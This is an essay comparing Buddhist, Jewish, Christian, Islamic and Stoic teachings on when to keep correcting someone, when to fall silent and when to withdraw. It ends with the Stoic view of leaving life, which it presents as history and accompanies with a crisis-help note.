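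The lay people had in effect overturned the bowl on the monks, without a motion or a list of grounds. They treated both parties alike, so whichever side was right also went hungry. Instead of continuing the boycott, the Buddha had food shared equally among the visitors. He told Anathapindika, a leading donor, to give to both sides, listen to both, and then favour those who spoke in accordance with the teaching.

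At Savatthi the suspended monk decided on reflection that he had committed the offence after all. His followers took him to the Buddha, who said they should readmit him, and the two parties reunited. The Buddha then told the monk Upali that a reunion is not legitimate unless the community has first settled the matter in dispute. The monks had come to Savatthi because they were hungry, but by that standard hunger could not have ended their quarrel.

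### When to speak and when to let someone be

Most wrongdoing never comes to a vote or a boycott. One monk sees another break a rule and has to decide whether to mention it. The Buddha discusses this decision in the *Kinti Sutta* (MN 103). He tells monks not to hurry to reprove an offender, but to consider first how much trouble it will be to them, how much it will hurt him, and whether they can get him to change. A man who clings to his views will be trouble, and a man given to anger and resentment will be hurt. The Buddha goes through five cases:

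| Trouble to the speaker | Hurt to the offender | Can the speaker change him? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Speak |
| No | Yes | Yes | Speak |
| Yes | No | Yes | Speak |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Speak |
| Yes | Yes | No | Equanimity |

If a monk can set an offender right, he should speak even when doing so causes trouble and hurt, which the Buddha calls "a mere trifle" compared with the good of correcting someone. The other man's unpleasantness is therefore not enough reason to keep quiet. If the monk cannot succeed, the Buddha advises that one "should not underrate equanimity towards such a person".

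The scheme treats success as either certain or impossible, but a monk will usually be guessing. It does not specify how small a chance of success justifies speaking, and it omits the case in which speaking would do neither good nor harm. A note to the translation extends the principle to any offender who cannot be rehabilitated, which would favour silence in that case too. Seneca's friend Lucilius, who thought he lost nothing by giving advice, might have spoken anyway.

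Equanimity is much gentler than the *brahmadanda*. The monk makes no announcement or demand, and he can change his mind the next day without asking anyone. But the offender may never find out that his companion has given up on him, so he is not shocked and has nothing to apologise for. The rule that Channa prompted is also stricter than this discourse, since it requires monks to speak up even to a man who has told them not to.

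### What the success stories leave out

Vaddha and Channa reformed, and the monks of Kosambi made peace. The compilers used these stories to explain and justify the measures, so they had little reason to choose cases that went badly. Some failures still appear in passing. The pupils left when their preceptors would not forgive them, and some joined rival schools. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Story about the Followers of Assaji and Punabbasu*, the two chief disciples admonish a group of wayward monks. Some accept the advice, some return to lay life, and the community later expels the others.

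The accounts of these successes are also incomplete. The story of the bowl leaves out what happened to Mettiya and Bhumajaka, who had planned the false charge, and nobody in it asks Vaddha's wife anything. We don't learn how the monks Channa had insulted for years felt about him afterwards. The Kosambi chapter does not identify the offence, so a reader cannot judge whether the suspended monk was persuaded or just worn down.

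Vaddha and Channa both cared so much about the community that they fainted when they heard they had been excluded. People who cared less would probably have drifted away, and nobody would have had much reason to write about them. The stories therefore show that silence can reform a devoted follower, but not how often it does. Modern research into exclusion is a better guide to that.

A community can use its penalties against someone who is right. After the Buddha's death, a monk named Yasa found the monks of Vesali collecting money from lay people and told the donors that this was wrong. The monks ordered him to apologise to the donors for insulting them. He went to them and quoted the Buddha's words against accepting money, and the donors took his side. The monks then planned to suspend him, but he escaped (by levitating, according to the story) and gathered respected elders to judge the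 case.

Thanissaro advises a monk in this position to do the same, and to look for judges whom both sides respect. If they rule in his favour, he counts as never having been ostracised. Until then, the monks around him will probably keep treating him as ostracised.

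## Jewish, Christian and Islamic limits on correcting others

In the *Kinti Sutta*, the Buddha advises monks to consider whether a reproof will work before they give it, whereas Jewish law starts from a command to reprove. Leviticus 19:17 forbids people to hate a brother in their hearts, orders them to rebuke a neighbour, and warns them not to "bear sin because of him". A Jew who sees someone doing wrong therefore needs a reason to keep quiet, and rabbis have argued for centuries about which reasons are good enough.

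### When the duty to rebuke ends

The rabbis of the Talmud, a record of legal debate compiled in Babylonia by about 600 CE, drew rules from the wording of this verse. Sefaria's *Arakhin 16b* translates the main passage. The Hebrew doubles the verb "rebuke", which the rabbis took to mean that someone whose first rebuke fails must try again. They concluded from the warning about sin that the person giving the rebuke must not shame the other so much that his face changes colour.

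The rabbis disagreed about how long a person must keep correcting a sinner. Rav said until the sinner hits him, Shmuel until the sinner curses him, and Rabbi Yohanan until the sinner answers with an angry reprimand. Three earlier rabbis had disagreed in the same way.

All three limits come from one quarrel in the First Book of Samuel. King Saul grew angry when his son Jonathan defended his friend David, then insulted Jonathan and his mother, and finally threw a spear at him. Each rabbi picked a different moment as the limit. On Yohanan's view, Jonathan could have stopped as soon as Saul grew angry, and the Talmud explains that he put up with more than the law required because he was so fond of David. So a person may apparently go on rebuking after the duty has ended.

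Jonathan left the table that day but stayed with his father, Saul, and later died in battle on his side. He stopped arguing without ending the relationship, as the *Qu Li* requires of a son.

One limit protects the rebuker and the other protects the sinner. A rebuker may have to put up with curses, but he may not humiliate the sinner, and in most conversations he will probably reach the limit on humiliation first. Rabbi Elazar ben Azaria doubted that anyone in his generation knew how to rebuke properly, and Rabbi Tarfon doubted that anyone could accept a rebuke. Tarfon said that if you ask a man to remove a splinter from between his eyes, he will ask you to remove the beam from between yours. In the passage's one success, Rabbi Yohanan ben Nuri's complaints got Rabbi Akiva flogged many times, and Akiva only loved him more. Ben Nuri thought this bore out Proverbs 9:8, which says that a scorner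 will hate you for a rebuke and a wise man will love you for it. Akiva was one of the greatest rabbis, though, so his response was hardly typical.

The Talmud does not explain why abuse should end the duty to rebuke. Perhaps nobody has to suffer more than a certain amount for someone else's good, or perhaps a man who hits his critic has shown that he isn't listening. But a blow alone might only show bad temper, and Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, required something closer to proof that the man wouldn't listen. His *Mishneh Torah, Human Dispositions* (Sefaria) requires the rebuker to speak privately and gently, and to explain that he is speaking for the sinner's own good. If this fails, he must try a second and a third time, and keep trying until the sinner hits him and says "I will not listen."

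Maimonides required the rebuker to carry on despite lesser abuse such as curses and insults (*Positive Commandment 205*, a translation from his *Book of Commandments*). A later commentator, summarised on Dafyomi.co.il, explains that Maimonides sided with Rav because Yohanan's opinion matches that of Ben Azzai, one of the three earlier rabbis, and the law does not follow Ben Azzai. Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century authority known as the Rema, let a curse end the duty as well. His rule is easier on the rebuker and probably does the sinner little harm, since few people who have started cursing a critic go on to take his advice.

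Maimonides treats silence as a danger for someone who has been wronged himself. His example is Absalom, who hated his half-brother Amnon for raping their sister Tamar, said nothing to him, and eventually had him killed. The wronged person should ask the offender why he did it, and forgive him if he asks for forgiveness. But Maimonides lets the victim give up on an offender who cannot benefit from being confronted because he is very boorish or mentally disturbed. Saying nothing to such a man is pious, provided the victim truly forgives him.

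He is much harsher about offences against God. Here the sinner's protection from embarrassment also ends if a private rebuke fails. People, including the rebuker, may then shame him in public, and even curse him, until he repents, as the prophets did.

In the same chapter, Maimonides gives a different reason for leaving altogether. He thought people naturally pick up the habits of those around them, so someone who lives among the wicked should move to a better town. If every town he knows of is bad, "as in our times", he should live alone, and if the neighbours will not let him do that without joining in, he should go to the caves and the desert. The purpose is to avoid moral compromise, so he should leave even if nobody has hit him. Maimonides would have had some sympathy with Jie Ni, the recluse who told Confucius's disciple that the whole world was in flood.

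In milder cases the rabbis expected people to stay. The Talmud's discussion of rebuke is followed by one about when a guest may change his lodgings. He may leave if the host hits him, or puts his clothes on his back to throw him out. Rav and Shmuel disagreed about a host who hits his wife. Rav thought this did not affect the guest enough to justify a move, while Shmuel thought the guest would end up fighting the host. Neither mentioned what would happen to the wife after the guest left. Guests have to be this patient because if they move, people will assume that the host is unpleasant and the guest badly behaved.

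### Speaking when nobody will listen

The rules in Arakhin cover what to do when a sinner reacts badly to correction. They don't cover whether a person should correct a sinner when he expects it to be useless, and the Talmud seems to contradict itself on that question.

In the tractate Yevamot (65b), Rabbi Ile'a passes on a teaching that it is a commandment to say what people will heed, and equally a commandment not to say what they will ignore. Rabbi Abba goes further and calls this silence an obligation, citing the same proverb about the scorner.

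In Shabbat 55a, Rabbi Zeira urges Rabbi Simon to reprimand the household of the exilarch, the political head of Babylonian Jewry. Simon replies that they will not accept it from him, and Zeira tells him to do it anyway. The Talmud supports Zeira with a story about a vision of the prophet Ezekiel. God orders the angel Gabriel to mark the foreheads of the righteous in ink, so that the angels of destruction will spare them, and those of the wicked in blood. The attribute of justice, which the rabbis imagined as a speaker at God's court, objects that the righteous could have protested against the wicked but did not. God answers that he knows the wicked would not have listened. Justice asks whether the righteous knew that. God then withdraws his protection, and the righteous die with the wicked.

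This argument holds even though nobody in the story doubts that protest would have failed. By Fritz's definition, the wicked may well have been hopeless. The righteous were still at fault, because when they kept quiet they could not have known that protest would fail. The argument also applies to Simon, whose prediction spared him an awkward meeting with powerful people.

People with more influence bear more responsibility for staying silent. According to the lines just before this on Sefaria, anyone who could have protested effectively but did not must answer for the sins of his household, his town or the whole world, depending on how far his influence reaches. Rav Pappa said that the exilarch's household had to answer for the whole world.

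Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Mitzva of Rebuke* (2016) compares how medieval scholars tried to reconcile the two passages. According to the *Sefer Ha-chinukh*, a guide to the commandments, someone who is sure that a rebuke will fail should keep quiet, since speaking would shame the rebuker without helping the sinner, but someone who merely doubts that it will work must speak. Others held that nobody can be sure a rebuke will fail, and the article tentatively includes Maimonides among them. Their view is consistent with the story about the marks, but it means Rabbi Ile'a's rule almost never applies.

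The *Sefer Yere'im*, a twelfth-century work, requires rebuking a deliberate sinner even if he certainly will not listen, because a person must not be indifferent to sin. Someone who sins unknowingly should be left alone if he would ignore the warning, because ignoring it would turn his mistake into a deliberate offence. In the Talmud's example, the rabbis did not correct people who ate until nightfall before Yom Kippur, not realising that the fast had to begin a little earlier.

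Zimmerman, in *Tokhacha II*, connects the dispute to a question from Aharon Lichtenstein, a modern rabbi, about whether people owe rebuke to the sinner or to God. If they owe it to the sinner, it is pointless once it cannot help him, and it may end a friendship, but if it is a protest on God's behalf, it does not have to persuade anyone. Lichtenstein used this distinction to explain a ruling by the Rema on sins that the Torah explicitly forbids. In the Rema's gloss, as Sefaria translates it, someone who knows that a group will ignore him should admonish it in public only once. The first rebuke makes the protest, and repeating it would make sense only if it might work. With an individual in private, he must keep rebuking until the sinner hits or curses him.

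The distinction is useful outside religious law. *Protest*, a short guide to Jewish duties between people, applies it to cases where someone is being cheated or humiliated. A bystander must object even if the offender will pay no attention, because other people may hear about the objection and remember it. After objecting once, the bystander doesn't have to say anything more. This seems about right, because it keeps futility from becoming an excuse without requiring anyone to argue at length with a bully.

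Later authorities also narrowed who is owed a rebuke. The verse says to rebuke "your comrade", which the Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century scholar, took to exclude a wicked person who will only hate you for it. UTJ's *Bite Your Tongue* (2025), a collection of sources for study, suggests two reasons for not admonishing an enemy: he may retaliate, and he is unlikely to listen. The Chafetz Chayim, writing around 1900, excluded Jews who break the law in open defiance. His student Elchanan Wasserman thought that this removed only the duty to protest, and that anyone with a chance of helping such people still had to try.

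The exclusion is a little too convenient, since it frees people from rebuking those they would least like to face. Samson Raphael Hirsch, who led Orthodox Jews in nineteenth-century Germany, argued that the advice to keep silent applies only to reproof at the moment of an offence and to appeals to particular offenders, not to teaching. He warned that otherwise nobody would be allowed to cure ignorance once it had become common enough.

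### Warnings in the New Testament

Early Christians inherited the verse from Leviticus. The Jewish community at Qumran, which produced some of the Dead Sea Scrolls, had turned the verse into a procedure. According to a commentary that Intertextual Bible quotes, a member first reproved an offender in front of witnesses and, if that failed, took the matter to "the Many", an official body of the community.

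The steps in Matthew 18:15–17 are very similar, except that a private conversation comes first. Jesus tells a disciple whose brother sins to point out the fault to him privately. If the brother will not listen, the disciple should return with one or two witnesses, and if that fails, tell the church. If he refuses to listen even to the church, the disciple should treat him as "a Gentile and a tax collector". Each step involves more people, so the offender faces more embarrassment only if he keeps refusing. The witnesses might also conclude that the accuser is wrong, a safeguard that Mencius's gentleman lacks because he examines himself alone.

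The plain meaning of the last step is exclusion, since most Jews of the time kept some distance from Gentiles and despised tax collectors. But in Matthew 9 Jesus eats with tax collectors and defends doing so. Just before the three steps he describes a shepherd who leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for one that strayed, and just after them he tells Peter to forgive a brother seventy-seven times. The excluded brother has lost his place in the church, but its members presumably still have to want him back.

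In the much blunter Matthew 7:6, Jesus tells his listeners not to give what is holy to dogs or throw pearls to pigs, which may trample the pearls and then turn and attack the person who threw them. This protects the teaching as well as the teacher, much like the *Manusmriti*'s rule against sowing sacred knowledge on barren soil. It is in some tension with the verses just before it, in which Jesus warns people not to judge and tells them to take the beam out of their own eye before seeing to the speck in a brother's. To follow both pieces of advice, a person has to decide who is unfit to receive the teaching without being judgemental. The beam suggests dealing with one's own faults first, and someone who has done so may find that fewer people are unfit than he thought.

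In Matthew 10, Jesus sends his disciples out to preach. In each town they are to find a worthy house and stay there until they leave, which is close to the Talmud's rule for guests. If a house or town will not receive them or listen to them, they are to shake its dust off their feet as they go (10:14). They do not owe it a second attempt, because that would take time from other towns. Seneca gave a similar reason for choosing his pupils. Shaking off the dust also makes clear to the townspeople that the visitors had good reason to leave, though it does not invite them to reconsider. Jesus adds that Sodom will fare better than that town on the day of judgment.

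The letter to Titus limits the correction of a divisive person to two warnings, after which Titus is to have nothing more to do with him (3:10). The Greek word for such a person, *hairetikos*, later came to mean a heretic, but here it probably means someone who forms factions. The reason, in the next verse, is that such a man is "self-condemned". Two warnings are enough to show that he knows what he is doing. A small congregation also could not risk many more if he was recruiting followers in the meantime.

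*Matthew S. Goldstone's Dangerous Duty of Rebuke* (Akiyama, 2020) reviews a history of how Jews and Christians read Leviticus 19:17. In Goldstone's account, some Egyptian desert monks of the fourth and fifth centuries rebuked only themselves and regarded silence about everyone else as true humility. Goldstone sees a parallel in the Babylonian Talmud, where the rabbis thought rebuke possible but ranked humble restraint above it. In Arakhin 16b, for example, Rav Huna waits until a colleague who has complained about him leaves before giving his own side, so as not to humiliate the man. Such restraint can work for two scholars or for a hermit, but a monastery needs some way of dealing with a monk who disobeys.

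### Benedict's steps for a stubborn monk

Benedict of Nursia wrote his Rule for monks in Italy in the first half of the sixth century, and many Western monasteries still live by it. Chapters 23 to 28 deal with a monk who is stubborn, disobedient, proud or given to grumbling, or who despises the orders of his seniors. Benedict says he is following the Lord's command, meaning Matthew 18, but he adds several stages:

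1. The seniors warn the monk privately, twice.
2. If he does not improve, they rebuke him in front of everyone.
3. If that fails, the abbot excludes him from part or all of the common life. A monk who would not understand the penalty gets a beating instead.
4. If repeated correction and even exclusion do not change him, the abbot has him beaten.
5. The abbot and all the monks pray for him.
6. If he is still no better, the abbot expels him.

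There are two levels of exclusion. For a lesser fault, the monk eats alone, some hours after the others, and may not lead a psalm or read aloud in the chapel. For a serious fault, he is barred from the common table and the chapel, and works alone. Other monks may not keep him company or talk to him without the abbot's permission, and any who do receive the same punishment.

In chapter 27, however, Benedict orders the abbot to break this silence. Like a good doctor, the abbot should send *senpectae*, wise older monks, to console the excluded man "as if secretly" and persuade him to make amends. Benedict worries that too much sorrow might overwhelm the man, and reminds the abbot that he has taken on the care of sick souls, not a tyranny over healthy ones. The secrecy is slightly devious, since the man may suppose that his visitors came on their own initiative. But the visits give him someone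 to talk to, which the Buddha's order of silence did not give Channa, and they let the abbot find out whether the penalty is working.

Benedict places prayer after the beatings and calls it a stronger remedy. By then the abbot has seen that his own efforts achieve nothing, but he is not yet allowed to conclude that nothing will work. Benedict then has him expel the monk to protect the others, since one diseased sheep might infect the whole flock, and not because the monk is hopeless.

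Chapter 29 of Benedict's Rule lets a monk who has left through his own fault come back if he promises to correct that fault. He takes the lowest place in the community as a test of his humility. Benedict allows him to return up to a third time, after which he "must know" that there is no way back. Some versions of the text extend this to monks whom the abbot has expelled. Most of the traditions specify how many attempts someone must make before giving up on a person. Benedict also limits how many times that person may return, and states the limit in advance. A Buddhist preceptor has no such limit and must forgive any dismissed pupil who asks. Benedict's limit spares the community from taking back the same man repeatedly, but it could also exclude someone whose fourth repentance is sincere.

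The beatings are the hardest part to defend, and few readers now would try. Benedict treats them as medicine for people who do not mind being alone, and he was at least right that exclusion has no effect on such people.

Chapter 61 of Benedict's Rule treats visitors more gently. A monk from far away may stay as a guest for as long as he likes if he is content with the way the monastery lives and does not disturb it with excessive demands. If he criticises something reasonably and humbly, the abbot should consider whether God sent him for that purpose. If he proves exacting or badly behaved, the monks should politely tell him to leave, so that his faults do not spread. They do not have to warn him twice or pray over him first, presumably because he never joined and has a home to go to. Benedict is right to distinguish a critic from a demanding guest, and a community could easily confuse the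 two because both are tiresome.

### What Aquinas expects of friends and judges

Benedict's abbot has authority over the stubborn monk, while the elders approach the monk more or less as friends. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas distinguished these two kinds of correction and held that they should stop at different points. In the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 33, article 6), he asks whether a person should avoid correcting someone for fear of making him worse.

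Fraternal correction is the duty to admonish another person privately for that person's own good. It cannot compel, and its only purpose is to get the wrongdoer to improve. Aquinas argues that a means has to suit its end, so a friend should not give the warning if the wrongdoer will probably reject it and become worse. Correction by someone in authority serves the common good and can compel. It should go ahead even if it upsets the offender, just as a judge does not withhold a sentence because it will distress the guilty man or his friends. Punishment may make the offender stop when he won't stop by himself, and if he is beyond correction, it still upholds justice and deters others.

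Aquinas considers the objection that a friend should keep correcting a sinner who resists, just as doctors tie down a delirious patient who fights treatment. He replies that using force is the role of officials. A friend has only words, and they don't help if they make the sinner worse. Another objection is that one should never abandon the truth to avoid giving offence. Aquinas answers that correction is a duty only as long as it serves its purpose.

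Aquinas requires less certainty than the rabbis in Shabbat 55a, who blamed the righteous for keeping silent without knowing that protest would fail. He lets a friend withhold correction on a probable judgement, but the friend must expect it to do harm, not merely to fail. The article does not settle what to do when a warning would have no effect. The *Sefer Yere'im* would have the friend speak to a deliberate sinner anyway, as a protest. Aquinas's reasoning here leaves no room for that, because he gives fraternal correction no purpose beyond the sinner's improvement.

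Aquinas does not allow people to stop correcting others for their own comfort. He again cites Proverbs 9:8 as his authority for stopping, but he quotes a gloss which says that you should fear not the scorner's insults but making him worse by making him hate you. For the Rema, by contrast, a curse released the rebuker from his duty. In article 2 Aquinas, following Augustine, approves of holding back out of charity, perhaps to wait for a better moment, but treats holding back out of fear for oneself as a sin. Only the person keeping silent can tell which motive he has, and he has an interest in mistaking fear for charity.

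Aquinas also says in article 2 that people need not go looking for sinners to correct, because they would end up spying on one another. Those responsible for particular people, however, must seek them out. A later Jewish authority, the *Ma'arkhei Lev*, similarly excused people from going to places where sinners gather unless they were sure they would be listened to.

In Aquinas's scheme, a person in office has less freedom to give up on correcting someone than a friend does. The Confucian pattern is the reverse, with ministers leaving and sons staying, because a Confucian minister has less power than the ruler he corrects. He cannot compel the ruler and has no other means once his words stop working, so he is closer to Aquinas's friend than to Aquinas's judge.

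### Leaving until the subject changes

Two verses of the Qur'an describe a much smaller withdrawal. In 6:68, God tells the Prophet to turn away from people who are mocking God's revelations until they move on to another subject. If Satan makes him forget, he should get up as soon as he remembers. Verse 4:140 repeats the instruction for believers in general and adds that anyone who stays while the revelations are denied and ridiculed would be like the mockers, so sitting there in silence amounts to joining in. The believer is withdrawing from a topic rather than a person, so neither verse requires him to count warnings, judge whether the mockers are hopeless or break off the acquaintance. He can return once they change the subject, even if they have not apologised.

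## Stoic views on leaving conversation, office and life

A Stoic might walk away from mockers to avoid joining in, like the believers in the Qur'an, but he could not say the mockery had harmed him. The Stoic school, which Zeno founded in Athens around 300 BCE, taught that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. On that view, another person's words cannot make anyone's life worse.

Stoics called everything except virtue and vice indifferent, but they still preferred some indifferent things to others. Stephens (2014), in *Epictetus on Fearing Death*, explains that they classed death, illness, poverty, pain and a bad reputation as "dispreferred". A sensible person avoids such things unless avoiding them would conflict with virtue. So a Stoic may leave unpleasant company if nothing else is at stake, but he may not desert someone he ought to help just because that person is rude.

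Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy in the Greek town of Nicopolis around 100 CE, suggests slandering a stone to see what effect it has (*The Discourses of Epictetus*, 1.25, trans. P. E. Matheson, 1916). He argues that slander works only if the slanderer can exploit a weakness in the listener. When someone announces that he has done Epictetus an outrage, Epictetus answers, "May it turn out to your good."

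However, a man who trained himself to be as unmoved by abuse as a stone might miss a true accusation. Seneca gives Lucilius better advice when he tells him to weigh people's judgements and not merely count them. On Stoic premises, abuse does real harm only to the abuser, because he is the one behaving badly. That could be a reason to stop giving him the opportunity, though Epictetus does not draw this conclusion.

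### Advice for people who will listen

In one letter, Seneca writes that he hardly sees Marcellinus, a clever young Roman who stays away because he is afraid to hear the truth. Seneca remarks that Marcellinus is in no danger of hearing it for now, since "one must not talk to a man unless he is willing to listen". He still plans to visit Marcellinus, and expects taunts when he does.

This rule counts against Diogenes and the other Cynics, philosophers who lived in deliberate poverty and admonished anyone they met. Seneca says people often doubted whether they should have done so, and he compares the practice to scolding the deaf. The comparison is a little unfair, because an unwilling man, unlike a deaf one, may hear the advice, resent it and remember it a month later. The Cynics also had no need to predict who would listen, and the Talmud's story about the marks on people's foreheads shows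 how easily such predictions become excuses for staying silent.

Seneca then seems to break his own rule by deciding to visit Marcellinus, who does not want to see him. He says only that Marcellinus can still be saved and that help must come soon. Perhaps he thought the avoidance was a good sign. A man who avoids the truth out of fear presumably suspects that it applies to him, whereas a man past caring could have kept visiting and enjoyed the conversation.

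Some of the taunts Seneca expected from Marcellinus were fair. One concerned Aristo, a philosopher who held his discussions while riding in a carriage. When someone asked which school Aristo belonged to, a wit replied that he was certainly not a Peripatetic, a name that suggests walking. Seneca calls such men mountebanks who would have done better to leave philosophy alone. Like Mencius's gentleman, he is prepared to find some truth in an insult, but he looks for it in his profession more than in himself.

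Seneca also counts even a pause in Marcellinus's faults as a success, because for people who are seriously ill "the blessing of relief is a substitute for health". This low standard makes it harder to count someone as hopeless. Seneca might reasonably have given up on Marcellinus already if only complete reform could justify the visit, but since a pause is enough, he has to keep trying for longer.

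### Listeners who have hardened

Epictetus was less patient with some of his opponents. Baker (2024), in *The Discourses of Epictetus with Running Commentary*, discusses chapter 1.5, which is about people who resist truths that are "all too evident". Epictetus says it is hard to find an argument that will move such a man because he has turned to stone, not because of the man's ability or the teacher's weakness.

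Epictetus describes two ways in which people harden. Some harden in their intellect, so that they cannot follow an argument or do not notice that they have contradicted themselves. Others harden in their sense of shame, so that they notice the contradiction but are not bothered by it and do not change. He thinks the second group is worse off, and he complains that the public admires them for their strength of character.

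Epictetus's example is a Sceptic from the Academy, the school Plato founded. Epictetus asks whether the man's senses tell him that he is awake. The Sceptic says they do so no more than in dreams, when he also seems to be awake. Epictetus then asks whether he can argue with this man any longer, and what cautery or lancet would make him feel that he is deadened. He decides that the Sceptic does feel it and is pretending not to.

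The Sceptic is a poor example of a hopeless man. Baker sides with Epictetus but accepts that the Sceptic may be technically correct about the gap between evidence and certainty. Baker's main objection is that the Sceptic is wasting his talents. Under Fritz's definition, a person can be hopeless only about something true, so a Sceptic who is right has nothing to be hopeless about. Epictetus also offers no evidence that the man is pretending. He rules out weakness in the teacher from the start, whereas Mencius would have checked for it first.

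The idea of a hardened sense of shame is still useful. Arguments often work by showing people that two of their beliefs cannot both be true, and they fail if the listener doesn't mind the contradiction. A teacher can check by pointing out a plain contradiction and seeing whether the listener is at all embarrassed. The teacher learns more from this than from three failed arguments, which could all have been bad.

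Epictetus did not think such people deserved anger. In 1.28 he discusses Medea, who killed her children to punish her husband, and says she acted on what seemed best to her and was mistaken. He would pity people like her, as others pity the blind and the lame. He also thought sensible people should take part in some tiresome debates. In 1.7 he asks whether they should refuse to argue with someone who uses trick premises, and replies that nobody is better equipped for such arguments.

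### The visitor who got no answer

The man in chapter 2.24 has often come to hear Epictetus without ever getting an answer, and he begs him to say something. He is neither abusive nor stubborn. Epictetus first gets him to agree that speaking well takes skill, then argues that listening does too, just as looking at a statue properly takes some training. He asks what he could usefully tell a visitor who does not know what a proof is or what it means for two statements to conflict.

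The visitor asks Epictetus to rouse his interest. Epictetus replies that the listener has to rouse the speaker, just as grass makes a sheep want to eat and a farmer tends a vine without being asked because he can see that it will repay his work. When the visitor mentions that he is rich, handsome, strong, well born and a good speaker, Epictetus answers that Achilles and Agamemnon had all these advantages and still quarrelled disastrously over women because they did not know what was good for them. He tells the visitor that if he wants to hear a philosopher, he should show himself worthy.

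Epictetus is more generous here than he sounds. He says he has nothing to tell the man, then tells him quite a lot, including what is wrong with him and why it matters. The visitor leaves knowing why Epictetus was silent and what would change that, which is more than Mencius told Teng Geng. But he learned this only by asking, after many wasted visits. The condition is also hard to meet, because he lacks the training that would make him a good listener and has come to a teacher to get it. Confucius only required students to make an effort, and this man had made one by coming back so often.

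Epictetus was easily the ruder of the two. He called the visitor ugly, too luxuriously dressed and about as interesting to talk to as a donkey. If the visitor had been a Stoic, he would have had no grounds to leave.

### Getting out of an opponent's way

The *Meditations* is a notebook of advice that Marcus Aurelius, Roman emperor from 161 to 180 CE, wrote to himself. In entry 6.20, he considers a man who scratches him or bangs into his head while they exercise in the gymnasium. He says that people do not take offence at this or suspect the man of treachery afterwards. They are on their guard, though not as they would be against an enemy, and they quietly get out of his way. Marcus wants to treat people the same way in the rest of life.

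Marcus keeps his distance without judging his opponent. He doesn't have to decide that the man is no better than an animal, as the gentleman in Mencius does, or that he has turned to stone, as Epictetus does. That makes the withdrawal easy to reverse. If the opponent is calmer the next day, Marcus can exercise with him again without either of them having to retract anything.

The comparison works less well for deliberate cruelty. Two men exercising together have agreed to some rough handling, and the scratches are mostly accidental. A person who torments others on purpose may do it again to someone slower to avoid him. Other people might therefore need a warning, which requires some suspicion. An emperor could also avoid people more easily than most of his subjects could.

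### Leaving office by degrees

Stoics expected a wise person to take part in public life unless something prevented it. In *De Otio*, his essay on leisure, Seneca says that the state may be too corrupt, or the person may have too little influence or be ill. By leisure he means intellectual work that serves the community, since he thinks people have a duty to benefit others wherever they are. A retired Stoic must therefore still serve others, much like the Confucian ministers who resigned and went home to teach.

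The exception for corrupt states could cover every state. Towards the end of the essay, Seneca considers the possibility that no existing state could tolerate a wise man or be tolerable to him. Leisure would then be necessary for everyone, and the duty to serve would never apply in practice. The Epicureans, the Stoics' main rivals, advised the wise to stay out of politics unless something forced them in. Seneca admits that the two schools can recommend the same quiet life for different reasons.

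Seneca took a stricter line in *On Peace of Mind*. In it, his friend Serenus describes being torn between public life and his study. Whenever something humiliating or tedious happens in public, he wants to go home and shut the door. Seneca first reports the advice of an earlier Stoic, Athenodorus. Athenodorus thought that public service is best in principle, but that an honest man is hardly safe among so many ambitious ones. Such a man should therefore withdraw and do good in private, for example by teaching the young or restraining people who are rushing after money. Athenodorus compares him to a soldier who guards the gates or looks after the arsenal instead of standing in the front line.

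Seneca thinks that Athenodorus gave in too completely and "fled too soon". A man sometimes has to retreat, he says, but he should do it slowly, carrying his standards and weapons. If he cannot serve in the army, he should seek civil office. If he has to live as a private citizen, he can plead for others in court, and if he is forbidden to speak, he can help people by his silent support. When even entering the forum is dangerous, he can be a good friend and a sober dinner guest. If he loses his citizenship, he still has the duties of a human being, which he can carry out in other countries.

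On this view, a person gives up only what he has lost. The *Qu Li* minister who leaves after three failed protests, by contrast, gives up his whole position over one policy, although he might still have done some good in a lesser post. Seneca also warns that pride may be what keeps a man from serving. Some people refuse to serve the state unless they can be consul, which he compares to refusing to fight except as a general.

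Seneca's main example is Socrates, who stayed in Athens under the Thirty Tyrants and encouraged people who had lost hope. The Thirty were a brutal regime that ruled the city in 404 and 403 BCE. Socrates held no office under them and could not have removed them. Seneca thinks he was useful simply because people could see a man who was not afraid.

Retreating by degrees is dangerous because an official can always find one more reason to stay. He accepts smaller and smaller roles, and his presence makes a bad government look respectable. Seneca knew this problem from his years as an adviser to the emperor Nero. According to the historian Tacitus, he asked Nero for permission to retire in 62 CE. Nero refused, and Seneca stayed at home as much as he could, with poor health as his excuse.

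Seneca's letters to Lucilius, himself an official, date from shortly afterwards. Lucilius had accepted that he ought to leave his career and wanted to know how. Seneca replies that he can give only general rules by letter. A doctor has to feel the patient's pulse before he can say when to eat or bathe, and a gladiator plans in the arena, watching his opponent's movements. This may be sound advice, but it gives an outsider no way to check whether someone has left too early or too late.

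In a later letter, Seneca advises Lucilius to hide his leisure as well as himself. Lucilius should not advertise his retirement as philosophy or use it to condemn the people who stay, and he might let them think he is ill or lazy. The departing minister in the *Qu Li* must be equally discreet. Seneca adds that Stoics never demanded every kind of public service, at all times and without limit. He also argues that the wise man's true state is the universe, so in leaving Rome he leaves only a corner of it. This is a consoling thought, but it would be little help to the people still in Rome.

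### The open door

The Stoics applied the same reasoning to life itself. Their doctrine of rational exit held that a wise person may leave life for good reason. It is described here as history and is not guidance for a person in distress. Anyone who is thinking about suicide should talk to someone now, such as a crisis line, a doctor or a person they trust. Such crises often pass, and help makes a difference.

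In *De Finibus* (3.60–61), Cicero reports the official Stoic position that the decision to stay alive or leave life depends on natural advantages, such as health, and not on happiness. The Stoics held that happiness consists in virtue, so a wise man is happy whatever his circumstances, and everyone else, whom they called fools, is miserable. Cicero's Stoic concludes that a wise man may sometimes have a duty to leave life even though he is happy, and that fools should stay alive even though they are miserable, as long as they have more natural advantages than disadvantages.

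Since the Stoics thought that hardly anyone had ever been wise, the argument implies that unhappiness gives almost nobody a reason to leave life. Plutarch, a Platonist who wrote several attacks on the school, found this position absurd. He objected that if health and money are not really good, it makes no sense to let them decide whether a happy man should live. The Stoics could answer that a person needs some natural advantages in order to act at all, but that would mean such things matter rather more than the word "indifferent" suggests.

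Epictetus starts with a boring dinner companion who describes every day how he fought in Mysia, a region of Asia Minor, and how he climbed a certain hill. One guest says he can't dine with him any more, while another would rather have his supper and let the man talk. Epictetus lets each guest decide for himself, provided that neither acts like someone "burdened and afflicted". He then compares life to a smoky room. He will stay if the smoke is moderate and go out if there is too much, because the door is open.

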